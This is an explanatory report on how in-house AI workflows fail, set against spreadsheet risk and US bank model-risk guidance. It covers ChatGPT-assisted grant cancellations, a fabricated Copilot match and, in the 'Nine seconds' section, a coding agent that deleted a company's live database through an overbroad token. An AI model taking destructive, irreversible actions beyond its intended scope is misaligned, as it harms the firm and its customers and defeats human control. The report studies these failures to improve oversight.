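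The main argument for leaving staff-built tools alone is that most of their errors do little harm and checking every tool would take too much work. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of just two organisations. If most of them contained errors and the organisations kept running, most of the errors must have been small, or someone must have caught them later. Inspecting every spreadsheet for three days would take almost 200,000 working days, or roughly 900 people for a year, and most of that time would go into low-stakes files such as holiday rotas and lunch budgets. The tools are also useful, and Kwak, for all his criticism, calls Excel one of the most important software applications ever made.

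The argument is right about most tools, but it depends on someone noticing the harm. Wells Fargo also kept running for the eight years its tool was wrongly refusing people. So an organisation needs a way to identify the few tools whose errors could do serious damage.

### Listing, ranking, locking and versioning

The usual controls for end-user computing tools start with a firm listing its spreadsheets and ranking them by risk. For the risky ones, the firm locks the cells that contain formulas, so that users can change only the inputs, and keeps dated versions that show who changed what. The firm uses the ranking to decide where to put its effort, and the US model guidance of April 2026 excludes simple spreadsheets. Researchers have tried to automate the ranking. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) presents a program that picks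 out spreadsheets for auditors to examine.

There is little evidence that these controls reduce errors, and some evidence that people do not use them. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites Butler, a spreadsheet auditor, who found that firms rarely write good practice into their procedures and that staff largely ignore the rules that do exist. It also reproduces results from an experiment in which students built spreadsheets alone or in pairs. Students working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong and pairs got 3.8% wrong, a reduction of about a third. But the share of spreadsheets with at least one error was almost the same, at 79% for students working alone and 78% for pairs.

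The three cases suggest why the paperwork controls might achieve less than expected. JPMorgan's reviewers already knew about the VaR model, so listing it would have added nothing. Locking its cells would have prevented some pasting errors but left the wrong formula in place. Versioning would have helped investigators afterwards. Any ranking of tools has to depend on what happens if the output is wrong. One based on complexity would probably have put PHE's files near the bottom, because they only moved test results from one place to another.

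In all three cases, comparing the tool's output with an independent number would have caught the error: a rate movement worked out by hand, a lawyer's actual invoice, or a count of the results sent. An inspector can make these comparisons without reading formulas.

### How well the comparison with AI workflows holds

The 65,806 spreadsheets are the best evidence that staff-built tools spread further than anyone can track, and a platform with thousands of agent builders could reach similar numbers. The person who wrote a prompt may also be the only one who knows what each part is for, like JPMorgan's mathematician. Panko reports that every study of this found spreadsheet developers overconfident, because people notice the errors they fix but don't know how many remain. A team that has corrected a few bad drafts could easily become overconfident about its workflow for the same reason.

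In-house AI workflows most resemble earlier office tools in that both can fail silently. Spreadsheets "don't tell you when they break", as Kwak puts it, and a wrong refusal letter looks just like a right one. A language model may make this worse because it can add a fluent reason for the refusal, whereas a spreadsheet gives only a figure.

Panko's error rates do not apply to AI workflows in the same way. They measure how often people make mistakes when writing formulas, and a spreadsheet applies a wrong formula exactly as written. A language model might ignore a mistake in its prompt or misapply a correct instruction. The research is a good reason to expect mistakes and omissions in prompts, but it does not show that 94% of AI workflows are faulty.

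Variable output also makes errors harder to repair. A conventional calculation gives the same answer for the same inputs, so once a bank finds a fault in the formula, it can correct it, rerun the old cases and list the customers whose results change. If a misleading sentence in the prompt caused the payment-relief workflow to refuse some borrowers, rerunning the old letters might produce a different set of refusals each time, even with the original prompt. The bank would probably need people to reconsider every refusal from the period.

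AI agents can do more on their own than earlier office tools could, but the difference is one of degree. JPMorgan's spreadsheet only produced a number, and traders decided what to do with it. PHE's process moved data without a person at each step, which is partly why the missing files went unnoticed. An agent can take more kinds of action, such as changing a loan record and writing to the borrower, so one error can reach several systems before anyone sees it.

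A vendor's model update can change how a workflow behaves without appearing in the bank's version history. None of the three cases offers a close parallel. PHE ran into a limit that had been there all along, and JPMorgan's formula stayed wrong because nobody changed it.

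## What has gone wrong when AI workflows made the decision?

The best-documented failure of an in-house AI workflow happened in a US government agency in spring 2025. Two officials used ChatGPT to help choose more than 1,400 humanities grants to cancel, worth over $100 million. The grant holders sued, and the case made public the prompt, spreadsheets, emails and officials' sworn testimony. There is less evidence on other incidents, and some of it comes from anonymous sources.

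### How two officials sorted humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) gives federal money to scholars, museums, libraries and archives. Its decisions normally follow a slow process in which outside experts review a proposal, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair makes the final decision. The agency almost never cancels a grant afterwards. One senior official could recall only a couple of cancellations in about two decades, all for breaking the terms of the grant. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened instead in 2025.

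That January, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and related subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending. Neither had previously worked in government, run a grant programme or judged a humanities project.

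Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". He then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet, always with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also specified an answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. Fox copied the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel.

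He did not tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" made matters worse, because almost any project about people has some connection with diversity or inclusion. These are some of the grants that got a "Yes":

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Digitising radio tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
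| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Supporting a museum of ornamental metalwork in Memphis | It promotes "understanding and inclusivity in the field" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Writing a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | None: the answer restates the description and adds "#DEI" |

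Press reports also described a grant for a museum's ventilation system that ChatGPT labelled as DEI. The answer about plastics is also nearly 180 characters long, though the prompt set a limit of 120, and a simple spreadsheet formula could have caught that.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody can tell from the answers, and some of them were "No". The answer was "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. Comparing those two answers would have shown what the prompt was selecting for.

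NEH staff had already rated the grants, so the officials had something close to a set of known answers for testing the prompt. They could have counted how often ChatGPT disagreed with the staff ratings and asked why. But Fox was using the prompt to find grants that the staff had not flagged, so to him a disagreement looked like a success.

### A review with no power to change the result

The lists then went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who had the legal standing to object. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he emailed Fox that the funding should continue wherever the explanation showed no DEI component, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

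DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had been the "final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. When shown some of ChatGPT's explanations under oath, McDonald agreed that they did not justify calling the grants DEI.

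Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox had the power to stop a bad answer but didn't use it, and McDonald was overruled when trying to stop one.

It is harder to tell how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label, so roughly 400 were cancelled without one. The officials treated any grant from the previous administration as suspect, so a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect it. In many cases, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a decision the officials would have made anyway.

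The people who lost their grants could not have learned any of this from their letters. The version McMahon reproduces cites the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. When the grant holders sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned generative AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to look again. The court, a forum in Bovens's terms, had every power it needed but still took months to obtain the facts.

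### The ruling of 7 May 2026

The government's lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending, as Collins (2026) reports in *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, an Associated Press story. McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. Cancelling grants because of the views they seemed to express, or because the previous administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and political association. Choosing which grants to cancel by race, religion, sex and similar traits violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. DOGE also had no legal power over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the agency's chair.

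The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". She reasoned that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without any meaningful review. Fox also testified that he agreed with some of the most damaging answers. He endorsed the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the film focused on "a singular race". McMahon concluded that when the government makes AI-generated classifications part of an official action, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

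This holding concerns constitutional limits on public bodies. The First Amendment does not bind a private bank, whose liability for a model's errors depends on other law. But the facts that McMahon relied on would be easy to find in a private firm. In the invented bank, the operations team also chose the model, wrote the prompt and sent out the model's output.

Better testing would not have fixed the constitutional faults, because the policy was unlawful however accurately the workflow applied it. If Fox had defined DEI carefully, given ChatGPT the full applications and confirmed that 99% of its answers matched the definition, the metalwork museum might not have been labelled DEI. But the documentary about the massacre would still have lost its grant because of its subject, and the people cancelling it would still have had no authority to do so. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether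 the characterization was correct".

Accuracy tests only check whether a workflow applies the organisation's criteria correctly. If the invented bank's relief policy told staff to refuse borrowers of a particular religion, a workflow that followed the policy perfectly would pass every accuracy test. Somebody has to ask beforehand whether the organisation may use such a criterion, and whether the people running the workflow have the authority to decide at all.

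The judge declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw them, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, on 6 July 2026, and the litigation was still listed as ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies, told grant holders that the government still had to comply during the appeal and urged them to file for reinstatement by 13 July. The appeal is unlikely to change the account of how the officials used ChatGPT, since the government conceded much of it.

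### A word in a résumé and the start of a contract

In January 2026 NBC News reported a simpler mistake at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE was hiring thousands of new officers. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course, while everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course in person. An AI tool sorted the applicants and sent anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" to the short course, including compliance officers and applicants who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

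The account rests on two unnamed law-enforcement officials, who did not know how many people had received the wrong training. It is also unclear whether the tool used a language model, since an ordinary keyword search would make the same mistake. If the officials are right, a test with a few dozen résumés would probably have exposed the problem, provided that at least one belonged to a compliance officer. The tool would have scored perfectly on a test set of only police officers and schoolteachers.

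Like JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, this error suited the people relying on the tool, because recruits on the short course were ready sooner. The opposite error, sending experienced police officers back for eight weeks of basic training, would have drawn complaints at once.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had better evidence for its June 2025 report on the Department of Veterans Affairs because it obtained the code. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written a script that used a language model to review the department's contracts. The script labeled more than 2,000 of them "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

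The workflow gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. It also had the model judge whether the department's own staff could take over the work, which nobody can tell from a contract alone. The model got many of the contract values wrong. It put more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure, and checking a few of the original contracts would have shown that it was wrong.

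Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to run his code and just act on its output, and that department staff were supposed to check each contract. ProPublica found about two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled. Staff may have had their own reasons, so the cancellations don't show that the script caused them, and the case is strong evidence that the tool was bad but weaker evidence that it led to bad decisions.

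Cutting off the input is an easy mistake that is hard to notice afterwards, because the model does not return an error when it lacks the relevant page. It answers from the text it has, in the same confident style. The humanities grants had a similar problem, since Fox gave ChatGPT a few sentences about each project while the full applications in the agency's files went unread. In the invented bank, the equivalent would be a lookup that retrieved only the first page of the relief policy and missed the exceptions at the end.

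### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence report. Among other evidence of trouble, the report mentioned an earlier match in London between Maccabi and West Ham, two clubs that had never played each other.

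The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told a parliamentary committee that an officer had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had been unable to say accurately where a piece of his force's own evidence came from, and learned the answer only because members of Parliament kept asking.

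Copilot added one false item, an imaginary match, to a document that a group of people relied on when they decided to exclude the fans. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that officers had looked for material that supported a ban. The group might well have reached the same decision without the imaginary match. But the case shows how a drafting tool can affect a consequential decision without recommending anything. Checking a fixture list would have taken a minute, but apparently nobody who handled the report did so in time.

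### Nine seconds

All these workflows produced text that people then acted on, but at PocketOS, a Utah company that makes software for car-rental businesses, an AI agent acted directly. On 24 April 2026, it deleted the company's live customer database in about nine seconds. Michael Hsu, the former bank regulator behind *Agent Reliability Profiles*, reconstructs the event in the newsletter essay *9 seconds* (2026).

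The agent was working in Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. The agent had access to a token, which works like a password, and the token allowed it to change live systems. It sent Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. Railway's website had more safeguards for the same request, but the route the agent used deleted the data immediately. The backups that customers could see became inaccessible at the same time. PocketOS's latest separate backup was about three months old.

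According to Hsu, the company thought of the agent as a development assistant confined to test systems. The agent's actual abilities depended on the token.

Online, different people blamed the company's chief executive, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic. In his reconstruction, Hsu attributes the deletion to a wider set of causes. A person with the same token could have deleted the same data, so the weakness existed before the agent used it. But the agent made it much more likely that someone would run into the weakness, and left nobody time to intervene. Hsu uses the case to argue for independent accident reports like those on plane crashes. His own prototype report is provisional. He produced it from public material, including posts by PocketOS and Railway, with help from two AI models, one of them made by Anthropic.

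The chief executive announced that the agent had "confessed in writing", and the confession made headlines. But a model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. The token's permissions and the deletion request are more useful, and they point to a remedy that doesn't depend on understanding the model. PocketOS could have given the agent a token that worked only on test systems.

Testing the agent on ordinary programming tasks would probably have missed the danger, because an agent can complete hundreds of them correctly and still hold a password that lets it destroy the company's data on the next one. The invented bank could check for a similar danger by listing everything the workflow's login can do in the loan system, including things nobody intended it to do. If the workflow only needs to record a payment pause, its login shouldn't be able to close an account.

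### The failures by cause

These five cases cannot show how often AI workflows go wrong, because each came to light in an unusual way: through a lawsuit, leaked code, disclosures by two officials, a parliamentary inquiry and an angry post by a chief executive. A workflow that sorts grant applications well for three years does not make the news. Neither does one whose mistakes nobody notices, as was true of Wells Fargo's mortgage tool for most of the time it was in use. The published cases therefore leave out both successes and undetected failures, which are the worst kind, and cannot show which of the two is more common.

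The sample is also odd, with three cases from US government bodies under political pressure to move fast and none from a bank. None of the accounts compares the workflow with how well the staff it replaced or assisted had done the same task, so we can't conclude that the AI did worse. The cases do show that certain faults occur in practice, and someone could look for most of them in advance.

| Cause | Where it occurred | A check that could have exposed it |
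|---|---|---|
| Undefined criterion | Humanities grants: nobody told ChatGPT what DEI meant | Ask two people to apply the prompt by hand and compare their answers |
| Truncated input | Veterans Affairs: the model saw only the first 10,000 characters. Humanities grants: it saw only short descriptions | Compare what the model received with the full file |
| No test on known cases | ICE, if the two officials are right: "officer" counted as police experience. Veterans Affairs: wrong contract values | Run cases with known answers, including awkward ones such as a compliance officer |
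| Excessive permission | PocketOS: a token that could delete live data | List what the login can do, and remove what the task doesn't need |
| Nominal review | Humanities grants: Fox copied the answers, and DOGE overruled McDonald. West Midlands Police: the false match reached the advisory group | Plant a wrong answer and see whether anyone stops it |

Most of these checks need no access to the model's inner workings, and a small team could do them in a day or two. The humanities grants appear in three of the five rows. Even if all three problems had been fixed, the officials would still have been applying an unlawful criterion, and they had no authority to apply any criterion.

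## What does bank model risk guidance require, and does it cover AI agents?

In April 2011, long before bank staff began building AI workflows, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management. Model risk management means listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models used to make decisions. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

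On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, looser guidance that does not cover generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve sent it to banks with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13.

### SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance

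In their 2011 explanation of SR 11-7, the agencies said that banks were using models for more and more purposes, partly because new capital rules encouraged it. Earlier OCC guidance had concentrated on validation, and the agencies now wanted to cover everything from a model's development to its audit. Commentators often explain SR 11-7 as a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how losses move together under stress, and nobody independent had challenged those models enough, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

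Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was a number. The agencies thought risk came mainly from models that were wrong and from sound models used for purposes they did not suit.

The agencies' main safeguard was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on a model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch has no influence. The agencies also warned that a model's users seldom question a result that benefits them. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan's traders benefited from a risk estimate that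 was too low and had no reason to question it.

SR 11-7 said that people who had neither built nor used a model should validate it, or at least critically review the builders' tests. It also said that banks should review every model at least once a year and test it again after a material change. Each model should have an owner, and risk staff should have the authority to restrict its use. A firm-wide inventory should record each model's purpose, any limits on its use, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked. The agencies singled out spreadsheets and other tools that users build themselves as "particularly prone to model risk".

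*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) lists comparable British and Canadian rules that explicitly cover AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the banks' sequence of steps as a template for agents in any field, on the grounds that it is the most mature description of such a life cycle. Little in the sequence is specific to finance. The officials who sorted humanities grants with ChatGPT, for example, could have written down what the prompt was for and asked someone else to test it. Still, a template in a research paper does not show that many organisations outside banking follow it.

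### What counts as a model, and how much depends on it

The 2026 definition is narrower. A model must still turn data into quantitative estimates, but it must now also be complex and use theory from statistics, economics or finance. Mathematical theory alone is no longer enough. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies wanted to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers (*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

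The definition covers complicated models even when they run in Excel. JPMorgan's risk model would still count because it applied statistical theory. Wells Fargo's mortgage tool might not count if it only added up costs and compared the total with a limit.

To illustrate the rest of the guidance, suppose the invented bank used a conventional credit score to decide on payment relief. A statistical formula uses the borrower's income, loan balance, months in arrears and earlier requests to estimate the probability that the borrower will resume full payments within six months if granted relief. The bank grants relief when the estimate is above 60%.

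The agencies use "inherent risk" to mean the risk that comes from the model itself, which depends on its assumptions, complexity, data and inputs. The score would have high inherent risk if, for example, the bank had derived the formula from years of low unemployment and was now using it in a recession.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, which is how much depends on the model. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or to manage its own financial risks. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A highly material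 model needs much more rigorous oversight.

This way of ranking models can miss serious harm to borrowers. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 text also mentioned poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. If the loans behind the invented bank's 20,000 requests average $10,000, the score affects $200 million of lending a year. That is 0.4% of a $50 billion loan portfolio, so the bank could reasonably call the score immaterial. By the same measure, Wells Fargo's 870 wrong refusals were tiny, though about 545 of those customers lost their homes.

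A bank may give more weight to purpose and rate the score higher. But the agencies' examples of important purposes concern regulation and the bank's own finances, not harm to customers. An organisation that used this ranking for grants or job applications would have to add harm to applicants as a factor.

### Effective challenge and the three parts of validation

In their 2026 guidance, the agencies describe effective challenge as the work of people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. They no longer discuss validators' pay or reporting lines in detail. They write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". In *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick calls this a notable shift.

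The shift is real but easy to exaggerate, because the 2011 text already called for banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. A colleague who works closely with a model's developer may find a flaw in a model that a separate department would have approved without much scrutiny. But the colleague may then struggle to get the flaw addressed if both report to a manager who wants to launch the model soon.

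Validation still has three parts. One is conceptual soundness, which means checking whether the design makes sense and whether the builders' evidence supports it. For the score, the validator would ask why the formula includes months in arrears but not illness, and whose repayment records the bank used. If the bank had records only for borrowers who received relief, it would have little basis for scoring the kind of borrower whom clerks used to refuse.

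Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 70% chance of resuming payments, and all of them received relief. About 700 should have resumed. If the borrowers' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5, so the count would usually fall within about 30 of 700. If only 550 resumed, the 70% estimate was too high. The bank can't run this test on borrowers it refused, because it never learns how they would have done with relief.

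Monitoring continues after launch because customers, products and markets change. A score that worked well for people who had lost their jobs may work badly when most requests come from people whose rent has risen. The agencies expect a bank to adjust or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected.

### Using a model before validation

In some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", the agencies allow a bank to use a model before finishing its validation. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about them, and set appropriate controls, such as limits on the model's use and closer monitoring.

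If a flood triples the number of relief requests when the new score is ready but untested, waiting for a full validation might hurt borrowers more than a few mistaken grants would hurt the bank. The bank could use the score and tell its clerks that nobody has tried it on flood victims. It could also let the score grant relief but send every proposed refusal to a person.

The 2011 text also allowed exceptions, mainly when a bank could not do the validation, for example because it had too little data. The bank had to document the gap and report it to users and senior management. Risk staff could grant temporary exceptions from validation, subject to controls such as a timeline for finishing the work. SR 26-2 adds urgency as a reason and does not mention a timeline. A team with a backlog can describe almost any launch as urgent, and it has little reason to hurry the validation once the backlog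 is gone.

### Inventories, documentation and suppliers' models

The 2026 text describes keeping a model inventory as "common industry practice". The inventory should contain enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at once. The text no longer includes the long list of suggested entries. A short paragraph on documentation mentions continuity and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. For the invented bank, continuity would mean that someone could still repair the score after its builder had left.

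Banks buy many of their models. The agencies consider the principles applicable to these models too, even if the supplier refuses to reveal the code, data or method. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, then check whether it stays accurate for the bank's own purpose. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate its changes. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 26-2 no longer explicitly calls for a contingency plan in case a supplier's model becomes unavailable.

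### How much the agencies loosened

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC's 2017 version mainly concerned banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Formally non-binding, but with references to "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
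| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Overrides | Banks should record and analyse cases where staff overrule a model | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

The agencies write that the guidance may also be relevant to banks below the size threshold if they have many or complex models, or activities outside traditional community banking.

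In a footnote, the agencies still keep their power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore act if the invented bank has been lending unsafely because nobody checked the score, but can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance on outcomes analysis.

According to Orrick, the agencies changed the guidance because industry feedback and recent OCC commentary indicated that it had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require those banks to validate their models every year.

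### The payment-relief workflow and footnote 3

The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of default.

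The payment-relief workflow would probably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because the bank uses a letter that grants or refuses relief, not a quantitative estimate about the borrower. Someone could still argue that a language model is a complex quantitative method, since it is a statistical system that calculates probabilities for the next piece of text. The footnote removes any doubt, because the workflow generates text and acts on the loan system.

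The same argument about output applies to the 2011 definition in SR 11-7, so that guidance probably never covered this workflow as a model either, though a bank could choose to treat it as one. But in the third footnote of SR 11-7, the agencies wrote that methods outside the definition should also be "subject to a rigorous control process". In 2026 they let the bank decide how rigorous the controls should be.

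The hypothetical bank could use several kinds of tool for the same job, but only one kind would be a model under SR 26-2.

| Tool that decides on payment relief | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score that estimates the chance of resumed payments | Yes | Complex statistical method with a numerical estimate |
| Spreadsheet that divides monthly repayments by income and compares the result with a limit | No | Simple arithmetic |
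| Software that grants relief to anyone who has lost a job and made no request in the past year | No | Fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Language-model workflow | No | Generative and agentic AI |

A spreadsheet, a set of fixed rules, a credit score and a language-model workflow can all be used to refuse the same borrower. Lighter requirements make sense for the spreadsheet and the fixed rules because a colleague can read them in an afternoon and work out every result by hand. That reasoning doesn't justify excluding the language-model workflow from the guidance, because the workflow is harder to inspect than the credit score.

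It is less clear how the guidance applies when a language model supplies an input to a credit score. For example, it might read the borrower's letter and enter "lost job in March". The agencies do not discuss this case, but the score is still a model under the guidance, and the quality of its inputs affects its inherent risk, so a validator would have good reason to check what the language model entered.

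A bank can also use AI agents to help validate its models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that when agents help validate a credit model, the guidance still covers that model, but the bank has to govern the agents itself.

### Which validation ideas work for agents

A bank can still apply the methods of SR 26-2 to an excluded tool, many of them without adjustment. The operations team can write down what the payment-relief workflow is for, and the bank can give someone who did not build it the job of testing it and the power to stop it. The agencies' advice to do more analysis when a model's use expands would have applied when the team stopped correcting drafts and began approving them. Their advice on vendors' models also fits, because the team customised one by writing a prompt.

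Only the 2011 text, SR 11-7, told banks to study overrides, the cases where staff ignore or change a model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. The clerk's edits and rejections are overrides, and the bank could collect them from the log with almost no extra work.

Materiality needs more adjustment to fit AI agents. Portfolio size would have been a poor measure of the risk from the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's customer database, since such an agent has no portfolio. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* ranks agents by their autonomy, how reversible their actions are, and how much a single failure can affect (the "blast radius").

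The same paper assumes that failures of agents built on the same language model are almost perfectly correlated, so it does not treat a bank as safer for spreading its work across many of them. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for everyday mistakes, because agents have different prompts and documents. It is more realistic for a faulty vendor update, which could affect every workflow at the bank on the same day.

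Other parts of the guidance work best for a system that stays the same between reviews. But Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent can take different actions when it receives the same prompt twice.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that existing controls fail because they depend on systems behaving consistently between validations. The paper focuses mainly on trading systems that keep retraining on new data. The payment-relief workflow does not retrain itself, but a vendor's update or a colleague's edit to the prompt can also change its behaviour between validations. The paper also reports that 88% of finance professionals have no operational governance framework for agentic AI, but this figure comes from an informal LinkedIn poll of self-selected respondents, so it is weak evidence about banks.

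An annual review could miss a change to an agent's underlying language model for months. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats a new version of that model as a reason to validate the agent again. Under the older guidance, SR 11-7, banks were already expected to validate material changes, but this works only if the bank learns of the vendor's updates.

The lack of a numerical output affects each part of validation differently. To judge conceptual soundness, a validator can ask why the credit score includes each variable, but cannot examine a language model this way. The validator can still compare the prompt with the relief policy line by line and check that the retrieved policy is current. Even for models within the guidance, the agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory.

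*Separating Automation Gains* keeps a workflow that has no language model in operation, as a fallback and as a baseline for the agent. The invented bank could do the same with its fixed-rules software. The rules would handle only simple requests, but when their result for one differed from the AI workflow's, a person could check which was right.

SR 11-7 also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a tester makes small changes to a model's inputs and checks that the output does not change sharply. For example, raising a borrower's income by 1% should barely change the credit score. A hardship letter has no equivalent of a 1% change, so a tester could instead make changes that ought not to matter, such as using a different name or reordering the paragraphs, and count how often a grant becomes a refusal. The tester would also need to run the original letter several times, because the decision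 might sometimes change without any edit.

The bank can also do outcomes analysis and express the results in numbers, but this takes more work because the workflow produces text rather than a probability that the bank could compare with repayment records. An experienced employee could decide a sample of requests without seeing the workflow's drafts, and the bank could count the disagreements. This would measure how closely the workflow follows the relief policy as the employee understands it, but not whether relief helps borrowers resume their payments, which the credit score is meant to predict. For that, the bank would have to follow the borrowers' accounts.

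### The argument over the exclusion

The agencies say they made the exclusion because the technology is new and changes fast, so detailed guidance might soon be out of date. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC adds that methods for validating advanced AI are also still evolving, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

Two weeks after the agencies issued SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision asked in a speech which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). She left open the possibility that some of them should.

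Banks had reasons to want the guidance changed. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to clarify how it applied to banks that use AI. Even the critical American Banker article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment.

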